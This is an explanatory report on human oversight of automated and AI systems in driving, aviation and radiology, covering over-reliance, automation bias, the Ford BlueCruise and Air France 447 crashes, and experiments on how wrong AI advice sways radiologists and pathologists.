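# Over-reliance on AI and the Loss of Human Oversight in Transport and Public Health

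## What it means for a person to oversee AI advice

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system, judges its outputs and can intervene in time. Carmakers, airlines, hospitals and governments rely on it to catch the errors their systems still make. For example, a driver using partial driving automation (Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body) must watch the road and be ready to act while the system steers and controls speed. A pilot watches an autopilot hold altitude. A radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked a suspicious patch, and an official at a transport or health agency reviews a safety rule that a language model drafted. A person at home with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance, then decides whether to believe the answer.

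The driver may have seconds to act, while the official may have weeks. They also do different kinds of work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between taking over when a system fails, as a driver must, and spotting and overriding a wrong output, as a radiologist must. They also describe a more demanding goal, in which the person and system together do better than either would alone.

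The person with chest pain doesn't fit this scheme well. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must appoint and train somebody to do. Nobody appointed the chatbot's user, but only she can stop a bad answer from leading to a bad decision. She is an overseer in the wider sense of the word, and probably the worst equipped of the five.

### What an overseer needs

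Oversight depends on four conditions: information, competence, time, and authority to intervene. Most failures involve more than one of them.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked information they needed to oversee its flight-control software, MCAS, which adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down when it should not have. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding MCAS to limited transparency and inadequate training, and counts both among the causes of two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. MCAS was not AI in the current sense, but pilots need to know what the software is doing whether or not it is AI.

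IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, made some unsafe recommendations. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but according to the EDPS, many lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

The clearest example concerning authority comes from outside transport and health. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal power to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because the managers feared scrutiny from above.

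Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by asking what a person needs to reduce a risk. Their "causal power" corresponds to authority backed by working controls, so someone who can only watch, or whose stop button does nothing, is not overseeing the system. "Epistemic access" means knowing what is going wrong and what would help. They add two conditions about the person's state of mind, which are that overseers must want to reduce the risk and must have enough self-control to keep their attention on the task. If supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the arrangement has failed, however well the company trained its staff. Such attention was at issue in the fatal crashes of Ford cars running BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. The law has moved in the same direction,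 at least on paper. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

### How much of the work the system does

A person overseeing an AI system has different things to check depending on which part of a task the system has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

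| What the system does | In transport | In health |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | Radar and cameras pick up lane markings and nearby cars | A wearable sensor records a patient's heart rhythm |
| Analyses it | Software estimates whether the car will hit the vehicle ahead | Software scores the probability of a bleed on a head CT scan |
| Recommends a decision | A cockpit display tells the pilot to climb to avoid another aircraft | A symptom checker advises the user to see a doctor today |
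| Acts | The car brakes or steers | An insulin pump changes the dose |

A product can automate some of these functions much more than others. The CT software does much of the analysis but none of the treatment. Partial driving automation performs all four functions for long stretches of motorway, but the driver remains responsible for the result.

Errors also look different at each point. If a sensor fails to register a pedestrian, the display shows an empty road, and only a driver looking through the windscreen can see the pedestrian. A wrong recommendation is visible, so a doctor can check it against the patient's notes. Once the system has acted on an error, the person has to notice it and undo it, often while its effects are spreading.

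The word "advice" can understate a system's influence. The EDPS points out that a tool that only makes recommendations has already chosen which data to consider and drawn inferences from them. The person who makes the final decision is therefore choosing among options the software produced. If that person accepts the output mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is effectively automated.

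### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its performance in the case at hand warrants. Under-reliance means ignoring or avoiding a system that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in a 1997 paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. When a fault is rare, most alarms for it will be false unless the designer accounts for its rarity, and people who have heard these false alarms stop responding.

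Experimenters usually apply the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to single pieces of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Experimenters can easily score responses this way when they know the right answer. But the participants in 20 of the 22 papers were novices, so the results are limited evidence about pilots or radiologists.

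This way of scoring misses some over-reliance on the road. A driver who reads messages for a mile while the car holds its lane has accepted no wrong output, but she has handed over the job of watching to a system that cannot do it alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that would include her because it covers inappropriate delegation as well as the acceptance of incorrect outputs. The paper is about language models, but the wider definition is at least as necessary in transport.

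Complacency and automation bias both contribute to over-reliance. Complacency is checking a system too little because it has usually worked. For example, a complacent radiologist skims the part of an image that the software left unmarked. Overlooking a tumour there would be an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output over contrary information or one's own sound judgement. A radiologist with this bias examines a marked spot, thinks it harmless, and orders a biopsy anyway because the software marked it. The needless biopsy is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice.

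In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

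The group with the aid nevertheless did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 in the group without it. The participants were students at a desk with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a cockpit. Still, an aid can improve overall performance while making people less likely to catch its mistakes.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed its wrong advice. This is a good reason to distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, as Ibrahim and colleagues do. Alberdi (2009) worried that the word "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the user and so leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. It is safest to use the word only to describe what people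 do, without implying why they do it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automation that managers and designers introduce without regard to its effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Fourteen years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why those tasks are so hard. She wrote mainly about control rooms in the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

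In Bainbridge's account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be the difficult ones. In practice, these tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines a person's ability to do either.

Taking over requires practice, and physical skills deteriorate without use. After a long period of monitoring, a once-expert operator may handle the controls like a beginner, making the process swing back and forth around its target. She then cannot easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or her own misjudged correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators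 might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator just summoned by an alarm has no time for this. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than routine work.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Asking operators to write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

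The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator can, yet they ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are good. The computer also works faster and weighs more factors, so nobody can follow it step by step in real time. The operator can only check whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She ended her discussion of training with the irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

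The paper is a short argument with few numbers of its own. It applies best to vehicles, where a person who has not been in control must act quickly. It applies less well where checking the work is much easier than doing it. An official can open the study that an AI draft cites and see whether it supports the sentence, without knowing how the model wrote it. A radiologist can read the image before looking at the software's marks, but this protection lasts only while the radiologist can still read images unaided, which takes practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

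### The error that remains

Simple arithmetic shows how much a weaker check can cost. Call the share of a system's wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects the catch rate. Then:

remaining error = system error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In an invented example, a tool for reading screening images is wrong in 5% of cases, and the clinicians who use it catch 80% of its errors. In 10,000 images it makes 500 errors, of which the clinicians catch 400 and miss 100, leaving an error rate of 1.0%. The developer then releases a version that is wrong in only 1% of cases. Clinicians now see errors less often and check less carefully, and their catch rate drops to 20%. They catch 20 of the new version's 100 errors and miss 80, leaving an error rate of 0.8%.

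The tool's error rate has fallen by 80%, but the number of errors that reach patients has fallen by only 20%. If the clinicians had kept catching 80% of errors, only 20 would have remained. A smaller improvement in the tool could even have harmed patients. If the tool were wrong in 2% of cases, the same drop in the catch rate would let 160 errors through, more than before the tool improved. A catch rate of 20% is low but plausible. Skitka's students rejected only about 35% of the wrong instructions they received, even though they knew that the gauges were always right.

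The catch rate can also fall for reasons other than complacency. A developer may remove the obvious errors first, which are the ones clinicians used to catch. The remaining errors are hard for anyone to see, so telling people to pay more attention will do little to help.

The formula also ignores correct advice that people wrongly reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of people working with AI must score both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone. In the example, the improved tool gets 9,900 images right. If the clinicians wrongly overturn 1% of those, they add 99 errors to the 80 they let through, for a total of 179, compared with 100 if the tool had worked alone.

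## Watching a system that usually works, and taking over when it fails

The arithmetic above is based on the assumption that people check less as a system improves. Experiments and crash investigations show why this happens, and why someone who has stopped watching often cannot take control in time.

### Why attention drifts

If a car handles almost everything itself, a driver who looks up at the road will almost always see what she expected. Each look also takes some effort and interrupts whatever else she could be doing, such as finding a charging station on the map. Few drivers weigh this up deliberately, but over weeks of uneventful driving they look up less often. Nothing corrects them, because the car usually drives safely whether or not anyone is watching.

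People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even while looking for them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where very few images show cancer. The readers missed 30% of the cancers, while experts who read the same images in a set where half showed cancer missed 12%. No software was involved, so rarity alone can weaken a check. It may also weaken checks on a very accurate tool, because the tool's errors are rare.

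*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% throughout. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

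After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, against 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The effect appeared even when the constant routine was consistently poor, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks, and people caught the failures very efficiently. They could easily see the malfunctions, but they didn't look for them enough when they had other work to do. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen in a later experiment did not help.

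Even with the better routine, participants in this experiment missed one malfunction in eight. Modern driving systems fail far less often, so drivers get much less practice at catching failures. The laboratory result may therefore understate the problem on the road, although drivers also have far more to lose.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew on such results to argue that complacency appears when an automated task competes for attention with manual tasks. People shift their attention to the manual tasks, which is sensible most of the time. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone does not stop it. The review also distinguished attention from gaze, because people sometimes look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows.

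Drivers of hands-free cars have nothing to do with their hands while they watch the road, so they tend to find something. On-road studies have found that drivers handle their phones and other devices more when partial automation is on than when they drive themselves. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did this considerably more with a later generation of one carmaker's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with the earlier one.

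### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in a Ford Mustang Mach-E, with Ford's BlueCruise system steering in hands-free mode. In San Antonio, a Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of him in the centre lane. Neither the man nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

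The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, examined this crash together with one that happened in Philadelphia eight days later. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford driver had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. Street lamps lit the road, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time. Investigators never learned why the Honda had stopped, though its driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

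The Ford driver had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and he could describe how BlueCruise worked. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera recorded where he looked during the last five seconds, while the car travelled about 167 metres.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 47 m |
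| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 33 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. During those five seconds, the driver monitoring system recorded him as attentive and gave no warning.

The system uses a camera on top of the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head, and software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the central screen, a side window or the windscreen. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds straight, a warning appears in the instrument display, usually with a chime. If she still doesn't look back, the warnings grow more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

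But the five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects a look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds, so each of the driver's looks at the road reset it. In principle, someone could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the drive looking elsewhere without triggering a warning. Each of the driver's looks at the screen also stayed within the two-second limit that US guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car device, but neither rule measured the pattern of glances that made his driving dangerous.

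A glance of 0.4 seconds can be enough to spot a hazard if the viewer expects one. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds to judge 80% of the clips correctly, and older viewers about 0.45. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night expects hazards even less than those viewers did. The driver also had to work out that the Honda wasn't moving. The main clue was how it grew larger as he approached, which is hard to see in a fraction of a second.

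### A stricter way to count

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, adds up a driver's short glances away from the road. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) classes a driver as distracted once these glances total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count ends only when the driver's attention returns to the road for long enough to take in the situation. The NTSB puts this at 2 seconds, so the San Antonio driver's looks at the road, which lasted 0.4 seconds or less, would not have ended the count.

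He had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each given after he had looked away for at least five and possibly eight seconds. Adding the four seconds at the end, the NTSB concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But most of the first look fell outside that period, because its warning came 29 seconds before impact. Counting only the time within the last 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the European limit.

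Even so, the European rule might not have produced another warning. A single 2-second look at the road after either warning would have restarted the count, and the car kept no continuous record of his gaze for that period. Another warning also might not have helped. He evidently looked up after the warning 8 seconds before impact, because only that would clear it, and then went back to the screen. Euro NCAP also awards points to cars whose collision-avoidance systems become more sensitive while the driver is distracted. That seems more promising here because it does not rely on a distracted person to respond.

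### Why the car did not brake

Ford's BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which slows the car when it approaches slower traffic. Above 65 mph, the system by design ignores stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors have never registered as moving. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up signs, bridges and overpasses, which can look like a stopped car. At higher speeds the system must identify objects from further away, which makes such mistakes more likely. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for an overpass may be hit from behind, so Ford accepted that the system would miss some stationary vehicles in exchange for fewer false alarms.

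This is a defensible trade-off, but it relies on the driver when she has the least time to react. The 65 mph rule is also hard to learn from experience. When a car slows to a halt in a queue, the sensors have already detected it moving, so a driver could watch BlueCruise handle heavy traffic for months and reasonably conclude that it stops for stationary cars. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the rule.

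Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such cut-off, but it acted only when the combined camera and radar data gave a high confidence level. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact. The confidence level was zero, and braking required at least five. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle at night at such speeds.

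### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman driving another Mach-E in hands-free mode on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help its driver. Both men died. As in San Antonio, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked.

This time the monitoring system recorded the driver looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and it rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image taken two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators ran a test in a matching car with a driver who held a phone in the same place. The system classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen when he looked at the phone, though it usually detected that he was looking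 away when he looked at a marker just below the windscreen.

The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can measure the direction of her gaze but can't see what is between the wheel and the windscreen. A phone in that space lies along almost the same line of sight as the road. To catch this, the car would have to detect the phone itself, or detect that her eyes were focusing on something close or moving as if she were reading. Measuring the direction of her gaze more accurately would not be enough.

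Euro NCAP's tests cover part of this gap. Its advanced phone test includes phones held at the upper left or right of the steering wheel, and phones held up in the driver's view through the windscreen. But the windscreen position excludes the central part of that view, so a car could apparently pass without detecting a phone held directly in front of the driver.

The phone was one of several causes, and probably not the largest. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis at some point. Ford's camera system was not designed to detect impairment. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

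She was also driving 27 mph over the limit, which roadworks had reduced to 45 mph. At her speed, the curve of the road let her see the Elantra for at most about 5 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds at the limit. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her could have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. At 45 mph, the cruise control would not have ignored stationary vehicles, and emergency braking would have been more likely to help. BlueCruise allowed her speed because it did not require drivers to use Ford's system for following speed limits. Even that system would have permitted 65 mph in a 45 mph zone.

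Investigators concluded that over-reliance contributed, partly because she seemed to be holding the phone where it would not trigger a warning. They inferred this without interviewing her or examining the phone's contents. The San Antonio case is better evidence about over-reliance. A drunk driver looking at her phone is dangerous in any car, but the San Antonio driver was sober, experienced and, by his own account, paying attention.

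### Whether monitoring and partial automation make driving safer

Older systems monitored drivers only by sensing the slight turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and sensed the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total. A hand on the wheel is also weak evidence of where a driver is looking. Ford's camera was an improvement, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

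Warnings change what drivers do. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice warned the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Windows of Opportunity*, followed people who were new to Autopilot over several weeks. On average, they triggered a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles. After the first week, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%, because drivers learned to respond sooner. Faster responses help if the danger is a driver who ignores the road for half a minute. They are weaker evidence of attention, because a driver can learn to do what stops the warning and then return to her phone.

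Emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes, but it is less clear whether partial automation does. In *Convenience or Safety System?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After accounting for differences such as headlight quality, she found that the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. Automated steering may prevent very few crashes, or something else, perhaps inattention, may cancel out the benefit.

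Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, reported that the head of the NTSB concluded more firmly that people's over-reliance on the systems keeps them from improving safety. The IIHS data do not establish that cause. They also come from cars built between 2013 and 2019, before BlueCruise existed, so they cannot show whether a hands-free system with a camera does better or worse. Still, carmakers have sold these systems for a decade, and they should have to show a benefit. Gaps in the crash data make any benefit harder to check.

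Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. This is consistent with the findings, but it is also worrying, because Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore a stationary car and the timer to accept a 0.2-second glance.

### Taking over

To avoid a crash, a driver who has looked away must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out. Like Bainbridge's operator summoned by an alarm, she starts without a current picture of the situation and has to form one while the car keeps moving.

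Horrey and Wickens (2007) used a driving simulator to measure how looking away from the road affected manual drivers. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard, and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took an average of 2 seconds and crashed more often.

These figures give a rough estimate of when it became too late for the San Antonio driver to stop. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 67 metres during a 2-second response. Braking as hard as a good dry road allows takes about another 57 metres, for a total of 124. To stop short of the Honda, he would have had to look up at least 3.7 seconds before impact and keep looking. His first recorded look at the road began 3.6 seconds before impact. If he had held that look instead of returning to the screen, hard braking could still have cut the impact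 speed to below 30 mph, and he might have been able to swerve.

Most takeover research concerns more advanced automation, in which the car asks the driver to take control. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to the request. They took longer when they were holding a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people take back control in a simulator without an emergency, and their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The average is a poor basis for design because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash.

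Drivers who respond quickly do not necessarily respond well. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck, Lorenz and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Experimenters measure reaction time up to the moment the driver touches the brake or the wheel, and the driver may not yet understand what is happening by then.

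A more basic problem with applying these times to BlueCruise is that most experiments start timing when an alarm sounds. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the car had not detected the danger, so it gave no takeover alert and the drivers had to notice the problem on their own. The measured times are therefore a best case for Level 2 systems.

### Air France 447

Pilots usually have more time than drivers to take over, and an alarm sounds when the autopilot disconnects. A takeover can still fail, as it did before Air France flight 447 crashed. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work with inconsistent readings and switched itself off. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their normal protection against stalling, the loss of lift that occurs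 when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls within seconds. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The correct response was to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot identified the stall. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify it either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

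The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, so the crew had working instruments and a flyable aircraft for most of the descent. But the stall warning was confusing. It stopped when the measured airspeed became extremely low, because the computers rejected the reading as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again, which made the correct action seem wrong.

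The BlueCruise drivers failed at the first step of a takeover, which is noticing the hazard. The crew of flight 447 knew that they had control but failed at the second step, understanding what the aircraft was doing. Paying more attention to the autopilot beforehand would probably not have changed this. The BEA also pointed to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, which is a matter of skill as well as attention.

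### Remote staff who assist driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis still employ people to help the cars. At Waymo, the largest US operator, when a car's software cannot determine something, such as whether a road is closed, it sends a question and the car's camera images to a remote assistant. The assistant answers but does not normally steer, and the software decides what to do next.

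This avoids the vigilance problem, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving well, but it relies on the car to detect when it needs help. If the car makes an error it doesn't detect, no person is watching to correct it. The assistant also starts with almost no knowledge of the scene, like a driver who has just looked up from a screen, although there is usually more time if the car is stationary.

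One human assistant can serve many cars as long as they do not all need help at once. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Two months earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many first sent an assistant a request to confirm this. The company said that the surge of requests caused delays, and cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion.

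Human assistants also make mistakes, even when a car is right to refer a question to them. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, the assistant answered no, although the signals were on, and the car drove past the bus.

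## How wrong advice displaces a correct judgement

The BlueCruise drivers hit stopped cars while their attention was elsewhere. A radiologist reading a mammogram with AI support looks directly at the evidence and usually has time to think, but a wrong suggestion from the AI can still lead her to abandon a correct judgement.

### One mammogram, from image to signature

Suppose a woman of 55 attends routine breast screening, and her mammogram shows a small, harmless shadow. The radiologist must rate the image on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. Without the AI, the radiologist would choose 2. The AI suggests 4, and its suggestion is already on the screen when she opens the image.

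She sees the suggestion before she has formed her own view, so she starts from 4 and looks for reasons to go lower instead of starting from the image. This is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement.

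Next she examines the shadow. A thorough check would include the rest of both breasts and any earlier mammograms, but she has many images to read, and concentrating on the marked spot saves effort. Often this works well. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient but could lead them to miss a cancer outside those areas.

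She still thinks the shadow is harmless, so she has to weigh her judgement against the software's output. If she believes the AI is usually right and that she often isn't, deferring to it is reasonable. She has no easy way to tell that this case is an exception.

Finally, the radiologist signs the report. If she overrules the AI and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record will show that she dismissed a warning. If she agrees with a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but few people will call the radiologist careless. Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Reading experiments can't measure the fear of blame well, because radiologists aren't sued over test images.

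Any of the four influences can lead someone to change a rating, but so can a good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their ratings after seeing AI output. Their explanations were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their stated confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A changed rating alone therefore does not show automation bias. The experimenter also has to know that the advice was wrong and, ideally, what the person would have decided without it.

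### Dratsch's mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Beside each image they saw a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
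|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 27 radiologists had an overall catch rate of about 27%, somewhat below the 35% for Skitka's students in the flight simulator. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

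Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, like the one in the example above. They gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median rating of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, without using an AI system, and presented them as a computer's output. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore treats the result as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does so in practice.

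Radiologists might catch more or fewer errors in practice than they did in the study. In the study, they met an error every three or four images, which gave them many chances to become suspicious, so they might check a more reliable system even less. But they have more reason to check when the patient is real, and a real system's errors may be easier or harder to spot than invented ones.

The radiologists in the experiment also never worked without suggestions, so the gap between the last two columns of the table combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% alone, for example, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. But if these cases were so hard that the group would have scored 30% alone, wrong suggestions took away only 10.

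Other experiments have found weaker effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

### Anchoring in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first on their own and then with a working AI model. Laboratories need this figure because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. With fewer, a genetic test can miss a mutation.

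Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again while seeing the AI's prediction. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

With the AI's advice, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 readings with AI, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 readings, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the AI. By this count, the advice slightly worsened the decision that depends on the estimates, even though it made the estimates themselves more accurate.

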